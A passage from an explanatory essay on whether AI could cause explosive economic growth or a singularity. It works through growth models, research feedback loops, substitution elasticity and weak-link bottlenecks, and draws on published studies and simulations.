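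That leaves one well-documented acceleration, from about 1500 to the 1960s. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the whole record a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth. The record before 1500 does seem ambiguous to me, and one acceleration is not enough to establish a general law of accelerating growth.

### Researchers that a factory can build

The case for a future explosion rests on the idea that companies could build AI researchers, not on estimates of Stone Age populations. These researchers could restore the feedback loop that broke when families became smaller. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* extends the idea to robots, which could build the factories and chip plants that produce more robots. AI and robot workers would also be ready sooner than human ones because, as Vox notes, it takes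 decades to raise and educate a person.

For this to work, AI must do nearly everything that researchers do, and new ideas must not become harder to find so quickly that the extra effort achieves nothing. The ancient record can't show whether either condition will hold. Roodman found that output can explode even as ideas get harder to find, because a larger economy can spend more on looking for them. Garfinkel found that Kremer's model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data.

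AI has begun to substitute for some human research work. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's count of 3.1 days of AI agent work for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August 2026. This figure counts the agents' running time, so it doesn't measure how much human research they replaced.

The same paper helps explain why dated predictions do so badly. Li and colleagues model AI research as a series of improvements that arrive at random, but tend to come faster as AI gets better. In this model, even a forecaster who knew every parameter would not become more certain, relative to the time left, as the explosion approached. If the typical error is half the remaining time with ten years to go, it is still half with one year to go. A missed date is therefore weak evidence against the loop, but a theory compatible with any number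 of missed dates also deserves less credit when a curve happens to fit.

### Which years count as the trend?

Forecasts that follow the historical trend differ widely depending on which data they extend. World income growth from AD 1 to 1500 gives a forecast of about 0.01 percent a year, US data since 1870 give 1.9 percent, and world output since 10,000 BC gives infinite output around 2047.

The economy worked differently in different periods, so a longer record is not necessarily a better guide. The short record is the better guide as long as extra output doesn't lead to more people, but the long record becomes more relevant if AI allows extra output to produce more researchers again.

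Roodman would object that this gives the short record too much weight, since economists have no equally natural theory of why growth has been steady. Standard models produce a constant growth rate only by assuming that an important input, usually technology, grows at a constant rate. Population is the most plausible such input, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, and growth in income per person did not fall with it. Rising research effort can make up for slower population growth, as it does in Jones's accounting, but then steady growth depends on several temporary forces happening to add up to 2 percent.

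Taking what it calls an ignorance perspective, Coefficient Giving reaches a more modest conclusion that even a forecaster who trusts none of the theories should give some probability to another acceleration, because growth has sped up greatly in the past. That is a good reason to keep 1.9 percent as the starting point for a forecast to 2050 while allowing for the possibility of faster growth.

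## How can a growth model produce a singularity?

Machines could replace people in production, research or both. Machines that only produce goods can speed up growth and even keep it accelerating, but income stays finite at every date. A singularity in the strict sense, meaning infinite income at a finite date, normally requires machines that also produce new ideas.

### Machines that build machines

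In today's economy, doubling capital alone raises output by only about a quarter, while twice as many machines wear out each year. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless technology improves.

If machines could do every task, output would be proportional to capital:

Y = A × K

where A is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of capital wears out each year, capital and output grow at the rate s × A − d. Suppose s is 25 percent and d is 5 percent. If a dollar of machinery produces a dollar of output a year, the economy grows by 20 percent a year. If it produces 33 cents, growth is only 3.3 percent.

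In both cases growth is steady, and it accelerates only if A rises as well. When better technology doubles A from 1 to 2, growth rises from 20 to 45 percent, because each machine's output is now enough to build more new machines. In their 2018 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call this acceleration a Type I explosion and a singularity a Type II explosion.

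Growth can take off even if machines can't do everything. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily machines can replace people. When σ is below 1, a shortage of people limits output however many machines there are, but when it is above 1, enough machines can make up for any shortage. Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), puts today's σ at no more than 1. It finds that if AI pushes σ above 1, much faster growth follows under almost any standard assumptions. Under the usual assumptions about saving, for example, people would not cut investment fast enough to prevent the acceleration.

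Natural resources could turn accelerating growth into steady growth, but growth would still be fast. Owners of land and other natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income. If their share were a constant 5 percent and machines did everything else, output would grow 20 times as fast as total factor productivity (TFP), so 1 percent TFP growth would mean 20 percent output growth. Today, with capital's share at about a third, the same TFP growth supports output growth of only 1.5 percent.

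Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation doesn't require a sharp fall in the cost of machines, as long as someone can build machines that do all work at some price. If a robot that can replace any worker costs $1 million a year and the worker earns $80,000, wage growth of 2 percent a year would make the robot worth buying after about 128 years, even if its cost never fell. Better AI would bring that date forward.

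All of this describes what would follow if machines could replace people, without estimating the probability that they will. The word "robust" applies only to the claim that replacing people would lead to fast growth. Even that claim requires machines to produce enough to pay for their own replacements fairly quickly, as the 3.3 percent case shows.

### Machines that do research

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that turns research effort into new knowledge. A common version is

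growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

The ratio λ/β, or r, is the number of times technology doubles in the long run when research effort doubles. If r is one third, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent a year. As long as people do the research, effort can't grow faster than the population forever.

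Machines remove that limit because companies can buy more of them as output grows. Suppose research effort rises in proportion to output, and output rises in proportion to technology. Then R can be replaced with A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Better technology now has two opposite effects. It allows more research, which raises growth through λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers growth through β. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β. It is steady if r is exactly 1 and fades if r is below 1.

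Let ε stand for λ − β, and suppose ε is 0.5 and technology starts at a level of 1, growing by 2 percent a year. The growth rate is then 2 percent × A^0.5, so it doubles whenever technology quadruples. The first doubling of technology takes about 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them add up to 100 years. In general, if g is the initial growth rate and t is time in years,

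A = (1 − ε × g × t)^(−1/ε)

which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(ε × g). With 2 percent initial growth and ε of 0.5, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. With 10 percent initial growth, it is 20 years.

| Year | Growth rate | Level of technology | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 50 |
| 80 | 10% | 25 | 20 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 1 |

The economy that starts at 10 percent growth follows the same path as the 2 percent economy from year 80 onward. Someone living in the 2 percent economy would notice little unusual for most of the century. The date of the singularity also depends heavily on ε. If ε is 0.1, an economy that starts at 2 percent growth takes 500 years to reach the singularity, and if ε is zero, it never does.

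This shortcut assumes that capital keeps pace with technology. Aghion and colleagues drop that assumption and still get a singularity. They set λ to 1 and write φ for 1 − β. With convenient units and no wear and tear, their two equations are

growth rate of A = (K/A) × A^φ

growth rate of K = A/K

Multiplying them cancels K/A and leaves A^φ. Technology eventually grows faster than capital, so the square of its growth rate must be larger than this product. The growth rate of technology is therefore larger than A^(φ/2), which is the simple case above with ε equal to φ/2. If φ is above zero, technology reaches infinity at a finite date, and income does too. (With λ at 1, φ above zero is the same condition as r above 1.)

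Trammell and Korinek put r at about one third for the US economy, which is below 1, using an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. At that value, machines that did all research but left production to people would not cause a singularity, or even sustain growth without a growing population. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, these machines would raise long-run technology growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

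There could still be a burst of rapid growth on the way. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The combined computing power of Nvidia chips in use had been doubling every ten months. The burst might last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate production.

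### What does infinity mean here?

Economists can use these models without believing that income will become infinite, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes it. The equations may describe part of the path well and then fail when some limit takes over, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run out of food. Even if the equation in the table above failed in year 90, technology would already have improved a hundredfold. The calculated date of the singularity is best read as the date by which the model must have stopped working.

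Ord thinks one especially likely limit is the time it takes to make each improvement and put it to use, whether it is a new chip or a newly trained AI model. He calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit before that date. This requirement doesn't appear in differential equations because they represent feedback as instantaneous.

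The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because factories have to make the new chips, the acceleration ends after three years and nine months. Speed then grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year, and remains finite.

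Ord thinks explosive growth without a singularity is the default once a model includes generation times. Differential equations can also produce this kind of growth, for example if the growth rate of A is proportional to the logarithm of A rather than to a power of A.

An explosion in one measure need not mean an explosion in living standards. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit. If production also requires physical tasks, infinite intelligence might raise output only modestly. Output explodes in their equations only if the AI can also improve physical technology without limit.

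### Which results need special assumptions?

A singularity doesn't require machines to do all the work. Suppose capital has an exponent of α in production, as it does in the standard production function, and an exponent of ξ in research. In models of this type, α and ξ are the shares of tasks that machines do. Technology, capital and output then all reach infinity at a finite date if

ξ ÷ (1 − α) > β

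The division by 1 − α accounts for feedback from investment, as some of the extra output is invested in capital, which produces more output. If machines do half the tasks in both production and research, the left side is 1. There is then a singularity if β is 0.5 but not if it is 1.5.

Aghion and colleagues first derived this result in a slightly more general form. Philip Trammell later found a mistake in the last step of their proof and supplied a correct proof. Jones noted the mistake on his copy of the chapter and also posted a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

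However, this result depends on the assumption that σ is exactly 1, as in a Cobb–Douglas production function. Abundant machines can then always push output higher, even though some tasks still need people. If σ is below 1, those tasks limit output across the whole economy. Aghion and colleagues apply this case to research, with machines taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Human researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which makes growth permanently faster but keeps its rate constant.

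Trammell and Korinek's results can be sorted by how much they depend on such details:

| Machines take over | Long-run result | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Much faster growth, which keeps accelerating if machines improve | Scarce resources can make it steady |
| Research | Anything from slightly faster growth to a singularity | The result depends on r and on whether research can run in parallel |
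| Both | A singularity in most versions | Scarce resources combined with weak returns to research, or a fixed limit on the pace of research |

In models where machines do all research but only part of production, the condition above becomes r ÷ (1 − α) > 1. If r is one third, machines must do more than two thirds of production. Another estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite, which allows for a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession grew, puts r at three fifths. The threshold then falls to 40 percent of production, not far above capital's present share of about a third. A modest disagreement about the past productivity of research therefore greatly changes how much automation a singularity requires.

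AI might also have a higher r than human researchers. Companies could copy their best AI researcher instead of hiring less able ones. They could also build larger systems, which may waste less effort than many separate researchers. But useful discoveries may require experience from the wider economy, in which case millions of virtual researchers would have to wait for information.

Incentives could weaken the loop too. A company that invents something profits from it only until a better invention replaces it. If AI shortens that period, companies have less reason to invest in the parts of research that people still have to do. In one version of Aghion and colleagues' model, partly automating research lowers growth for this reason.

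However, growth can explode even if automation is slow. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that learn tasks from data the economy generates. When the economy moves toward full automation, the last tasks are always automated slowly. Growth still explodes once capital can accumulate, while wages stagnate in the long run.

### A network of research sectors

The value of r varies widely between industries, which a single figure for the whole economy does not show. Trammell and Korinek estimate that r has been about 5 in semiconductors, assuming chip designers did not benefit from research in other industries, because the efficiency of chips grew five times as fast as the number of people working to improve them. For AI software, they estimate that r is above 1.

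These differences matter because advances in one sector help the others advance. Better chips let companies run more AI researchers, which can improve both software and chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. The links form two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, better technology makes research itself more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more machines to do it.

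Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity arrives within six years.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains that whether growth explodes depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research returns diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth would be only 13 percent. At 8 percent, the economy's long-run growth rate would double.

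A rough calculation shows why the threshold is so low. It starts by doubling AI labour, the work that all AI systems together can do. If AI did all chip research, an r of 5 means that chips would eventually double five times, and so would the AI labour they can run. If AI did all production, output would double once and pay for twice as many chips. The table adds up the loops, using 5 for chips, 1.2 for software and one third for other research. At lower levels of automation, each loop shrinks in proportion.

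| Loop | Strength if AI does every task | Strength if AI does 13% of tasks everywhere | Strength in the six-year scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip research | 5 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Software research | 1.2 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| Production | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Other research | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Total | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A total above 1 means each doubling of AI labour leads to more than one further doubling, so growth explodes. This version simplifies the published model. In it, automating a chip research task is five times as effective as automating a production task, while Davidson and his co-authors find a factor of about ten. It still gives the same 13 percent as the published model. About two thirds of the total comes from chips.

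Feedback also raises growth substantially well below the threshold. When the total is 0.5, each round of feedback adds half as much growth as the last, so growth doubles (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). In this version, that happens about halfway to the threshold, at a slightly lower level of automation than the published 8 percent.

### How solid is the six-year date?

The threshold stays far below full automation even under some fairly pessimistic assumptions. If chips are nearing physical limits and their r falls from 5 to 1, the threshold rises from 13 to 28 percent in the rough calculation.

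The six-year scenario depends mainly on software. If AI did all software research and nothing else, growth would explode only if the r of software were above 1. Adding 5 percent automation elsewhere lowers this threshold to about 0.7, mostly because of chips. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) cite a central estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They also cite a range of 0.5 to 2, which allows for experiments having to share scarce computing power. Both ranges include values above and below the threshold. In what they call a rough research note, they put the chance that software research alone would keep AI progress accelerating at about 50 percent.

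Even if growth does explode, the date can vary by decades. The formula for the simple case gives a rough test. The computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year, so software efficiency triples every year, a continuous growth rate of about 110 percent. If AI did all software research at that initial pace and the number of chips stayed fixed, ε would be λ × (1 − 1/r), and software efficiency would reach infinity after the following number of years:

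| r of software | Years if λ is 1 | Years if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | never |
| 1.0 | never | never |
| 1.05 | 19 | 38 |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The central estimate of r, 1.2, gives a wait of 5.5 years if researchers never duplicate work. This matches the published date closely, but partly by luck, because the simulation includes chips and the rest of the economy and this test leaves them out. The date is sensitive to r in both. In this test, raising r from 1.05 to 1.2 cuts the wait from 19 years to 5.5, and no measurement of r is nearly that precise. The starting pace matters just as much, because halving it doubles every wait in the table. Growth in the number of chips would shorten the waits.

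Davidson and his co-authors call the six-year result an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they warn that output may take many decades to reach infinity when the loops are only just strong enough. In their column, they describe the overall result as "a statement about possibility".

The clock also starts only when AI does all software research, and OpenAI's count of agent running time can't show how close that is.

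Setting σ equal to 1 is the assumption most favourable to a singularity. If σ were lower, tasks that only people can do would weaken the loops as AI labour became abundant. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti examine this problem in detail. Davidson and his co-authors accept that such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Their six-year calculation leaves bottlenecks out, so it is a poor forecast of when a singularity would happen, though a reasonable guide to how fast the loops could run without obstacles.

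### A version to experiment with

*GATE* (2025) describes a computer model of the same name, built by the research group Epoch AI, that lets users change many of these assumptions. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better software. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks and lets companies run more digital workers. That raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

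In GATE, hardware and software improve according to the same kind of idea production function as before, with spending in place of researchers. Unlike simpler models, GATE also assumes that building a lot of computing capacity at once costs more per chip and that efficiency gains slow down near physical limits. Users can set how easily AI replaces people and whether displaced workers move to other tasks or leave the labour force.

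Trammell and Korinek include Epoch AI's GATE among models that predict almost complete automation of research within several years, followed by rapid growth, though they describe parts of these models as speculative. GATE's prediction depends on investment, which an imaginary planner chooses for the whole economy to maximise the long-run value of consumption. In the basic version, the planner also knows the future, so it can spend heavily on AI long before the benefits arrive. Real investors don't know the future, and companies don't receive all the benefits of their research. Epoch AI offers optional settings for both problems and expects uncertainty to moderate investment and automation.

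Epoch AI also lists limitations that could bias the results in either direction. GATE leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, so it understates growth. It also leaves out shortages of training data and treats the set of tasks in the economy as fixed, although people keep inventing new ones. Both simplifications probably make automation look too easy.

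## What could slow the acceleration down?

People still have to do some tasks, and those tasks may hold back the whole economy no matter how good machines get at everything else. Economists call such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-rings brittle. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer, the economist behind the population model, to develop a theory of production in which one bad part can ruin the whole product.

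Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026) centers on weak links. Jones argues that most of the gain from AI won't come until machines do the vast majority of tasks. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but a person still decides which matrix to invert.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) contains the model behind this argument. The 29 March 2026 version includes a warning that the numbers may change, and some had already changed since January.

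### Infinite software, finite output

The importance of a weak link depends on σ, which here measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose a construction firm needs both planning and building, and σ is 0.5. In the simplest case, its output is

Y = 1 / (1/P + 1/B)

where P is the amount of planning and B is the amount of building. If both are 2, output is 1. If AI doubles planning to 4, output rises to 1.33. If planning becomes infinite, 1/P falls to zero and output is 2, the same as B. Better planning can't raise it any further. If σ were 1, the firm's output would be √(P × B), and infinite planning would mean infinite output.

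For any σ below 1, the equation for many tasks is

Y^(−p) = Y₁^(−p) + Y₂^(−p) + …, where p = (1 − σ) / σ

(The full model also gives each task a weight for its importance.) In a competitive market, each term's share of the total equals that task's share of costs. Now suppose machines become infinitely productive at a group of tasks with a combined cost share of s. Their terms fall to zero, so only 1 − s of the total is left:

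new Y^(−p) = (1 − s) × old Y^(−p)

Solving for output gives the formula that Jones and Tonetti use:

new Y / old Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger GDP becomes.

| Share of GDP made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
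| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. They report that an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by 18 percent at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19 percent. Conversable Economist also reports 19 percent, but for a case in which AI replaces 50 percent of inputs. If cognitive work earned half of GDP, the gain would be 35 percent.

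The formula understates these gains in one respect, because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed and so assumes that people who lose cognitive jobs produce nothing. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for those jobs would double. The gain at σ = 0.3 would then be about 48 percent instead of 19 percent, which is still far from an explosion.

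### Is σ really that low?

Nobody can observe σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One review of this literature argues for an average of 0.3, while two recent studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates should be higher than σ because they also include firms moving tasks from people to machines, while σ measures substitution when machines keep doing the same tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ.

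They also look at what businesses pay for computing. If σ were above 1, firms would have bought so many more computers as prices fell that computers took a growing share of income. In US private business, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

This is decent evidence against a σ above 1, but it does not show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.75. The effect of automating cognitive work ranges from a 19 percent gain at 0.3 to more than a tripling at 0.75. The temporary rise in the 1990s also suggests that a technology's share of income can grow while firms are finding new uses for it, even if it is getting cheaper.

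### How much past growth came from automation?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is as cheap as a worker. Because the two cost the same at that point, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. They point out that a college graduate today, without a computer, is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

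They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = b + s_K × m

where b is how fast TFP would grow if machines improved no faster than people, m is how much faster machines improve, and s_K is capital's share of income. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, they estimate that b was at most −0.1 percent a year and m at least 3.6 percentage points. Capital's share averaged 35 percent. Since −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 is about 1.2, these numbers reproduce actual TFP growth, and nearly all of it comes from machines improving faster than people.

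To get these estimates, they needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry, including 100 for car making, and to estimate how much of each one machines did in different decades. They call this a "heroic measurement". By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

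Jones and Tonetti also imagine an economy in which machines improved just as fast after 1950 but never took over another task. That economy would have lost 87 percent of the TFP growth since then. Machines would have become much more productive at a fixed list of tasks, but the tasks still done by people would have held back total output.

The 87 percent figure depends heavily on σ. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. If the AI tool overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the lower limit on the machines' lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. In January, Jones and Tonetti had put the lead at 5 points or more. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave in February, reports that automation explained around half of past growth. The general claim that growth required machines to take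 over more and more tasks seems more reliable than any of these figures.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then add the feedback loop between output and research, in which better machines also take over more tasks. They simulate it twice. One simulation continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. These are the results in the March 2026 version:

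| | Past patterns continue | The whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

A gain of 13 percent by 2060 is more than four times the 3 percent that Wynne and Derr's AI boost adds to income.

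Each simulation has three versions, because past data can't show whether machines will eventually do everything. If past patterns continue and machines take over every task, growth explodes, and Balsinde reports that income becomes infinite after about two centuries. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the middle version, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and growth climbs very slowly towards 19 percent a year.

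These three futures look the same for the next 75 years, so someone forecasting income in 2050 can ignore whether machines will ever do everything, as long as past patterns continue. But for the same reason, decades of growth data would not show which future was coming.

The 19 percent figure is also extremely sensitive to the assumptions. In the middle version, the feedback between output and automation has 95 percent of the strength needed for an explosion. Under Jones and Tonetti's approximation, it would reach that threshold if machines took over about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7 percent, a difference too small for anyone to measure. The figure also depends on the population growing by 1 percent a year forever. Population growth of 0.3 percent would reduce the figure to about 6 percent.

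The simulation based on computers reaches infinite income in 2060, but it starts in 2020 with the economy already growing by 4.2 percent a year. US growth did not jump to that rate and stay there, so the 2060 date is better read as about 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers.

In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the simulation based on computers reaches 13 percent by 2040, up from nearly 10 in his earlier numbers, while the results for continuing past patterns hardly change. Jones describes the essay's perspective as "inherently speculative" and likely to prove wrong in many ways (quoted in Kling 2026, *AI links, 8/21/2026*).

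Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm, since an attacker only has to break one link. Jones worries that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab long before AI has automated enough tasks to make the country much richer. This is one reason he wants far more spending on safety.

### Smaller estimates from 2024

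Other economists have estimated AI's effect over a single decade, based on the tasks it could take over. The basic calculation multiplies these tasks' share of the economy by the average cost saving. If AI cut costs by 15 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, for example, productivity would rise by 0.75 percent in total. The best-known estimate, published by Acemoglu in 2024, is a gain of 0.71 percent over a decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices that same year and found that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth. That is about 7 percent over ten years, ten times Acemoglu's figure.

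Both estimates depend on what AI seemed likely to do when the economists made them. The calculation also leaves out new ideas that AI might produce, so it can't generate an acceleration like the one in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. But Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points is still more than the half point that growth gains by 2075 if past patterns continue. The slow simulation therefore shows quite a small gain over the next decade, even compared with estimates that leave out AI's effect on research.

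### What if machines can do the last tasks too?

Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep doing some tasks for several more decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. In a July 2026 reply to Jones, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor predicts that general-purpose robots will arrive around 2030, so AI will outperform people by about then at any of these tasks that growth requires. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

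On this view, σ stops mattering once people no longer limit production. This is partly true, because firms can build more of whichever machine is the bottleneck. But other inputs can still be scarce. The blogger expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist notes that AI can't create land or natural resources. Growth would still depend on how easily the economy can do without those inputs.

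The blogger also objects that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of recent AI. The criticism is fair, because a model fitted to those years can't show a later break. The main evidence for such a break is a graph from the research group METR, which shows AI completing longer and longer tasks. The graph is good evidence for cognitive work, but the blogger only asserts that the pattern extends to physical tasks, and the forecast of 30 percent growth depends on that assertion.

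Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model's structure instead. The model has a single stock of ideas, and each new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, but real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't speed up its own development separately from the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti also take their equation for research from a period when people did nearly all the research, whereas AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

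The point about bottlenecks is weaker than it looks, because companies have always had reasons to automate their scarcest and most expensive tasks, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes their efforts. Coey's objection about AI improving itself is stronger, because nothing in the data since 1950 resembles it, though Coey admits that suggesting changes to a model is far easier than building a better one.

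### Working around a bottleneck

People may not need to automate a weak link if they can reorganise production to rely on it less. A company that can't automate face-to-face sales, for example, might redesign its product so that customers can buy it online. This makes σ higher in the long run than in the short run, when everyone still works in the old way.

Reorganisation has usually been slow, though. Rinehart (2026) notes in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that American factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, some 60 years after Edison's first experiments with electric light. He quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Jones gives the more recent example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency,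 held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

Radiology is another of Jones's examples. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do many things besides reading scans, and AI that helps with the scans can make the rest of their work more valuable. So AI can be excellent at the best-known part of a job for years without replacing the person who does it.

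AI could shorten such delays by helping to redesign factories and offices, but it might not shorten the time needed to build them or to change the law.

### Does slow automation prevent an explosion?

When σ is low, most of the gain comes at the end. In the table above, making 90 percent of the economy infinitely productive multiplies output by only 2.7 if σ is 0.3. The next 9 percent multiplies it by another 2.7, and the last 1 percent removes the limit on output. Output could therefore seem to respond weakly to AI for a long time and then rise very fast.

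*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, accepts this pattern and rates slow automation among the more compelling objections to explosive growth. But the objection holds only if AI needs far more computing power and data to do everything than it needs to start speeding up growth. If it needs only slightly more, the last tasks will be automated soon after the first. The review concludes that slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

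Davidson and his co-authors also find that growth can explode if automation is fast enough, and Farboodi and colleagues find that it can explode even if automation is slow. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's simulations once machines take over all the remaining tasks. These economists differ mainly over when an explosion could happen.

### The speed of automation matters more than σ

A rough rule from Jones and Tonetti's model makes it possible to compare the disagreements. As long as capital's share of income is steady and people hardly improve at individual tasks,

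growth of income per person ≈ x / (1 − σ)

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The table applies the rule to the historical rate for private business, the rate for the computer industry, and the rate needed for 30 percent growth if σ is 0.3.

| Human tasks taken over each year | Time for human tasks to halve | Growth if σ = 0.2 | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.5 |
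|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business) | 41 years | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 4.2% (computers) | 17 years | 5.3% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| 21% (needed for 30% growth) | 3 years | 26% | 30% | 42% |

Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases growth by 60 percent at any given speed of automation. Moving from the historical speed to the speed Bayesian Investor's forecast requires increases growth about twelvefold. The speed of automation is therefore by far the most important disagreement, though economists have spent much more effort on measuring σ.

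This fits a survey by Karger and colleagues, which found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of how fast they expect AI to progress. Two people can expect equally capable AI in 2030 and still disagree about how soon it will wire houses and look after patients.

Past data favour a slower acceleration. On Jones and Tonetti's measure, the rate of automation in private business has been fairly stable since 1950 and has slowed a little since 2000, though in software it has risen substantially. A forecaster who gives weight to both facts should expect weak links to keep growth well below 30 percent for some years, but shouldn't rely on a delay of 75 years. That figure assumes that machines will take over physical and caring work about as gradually as they have since 1950. General-purpose robots would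 speed this up.

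## How do economists put human extinction into a model?

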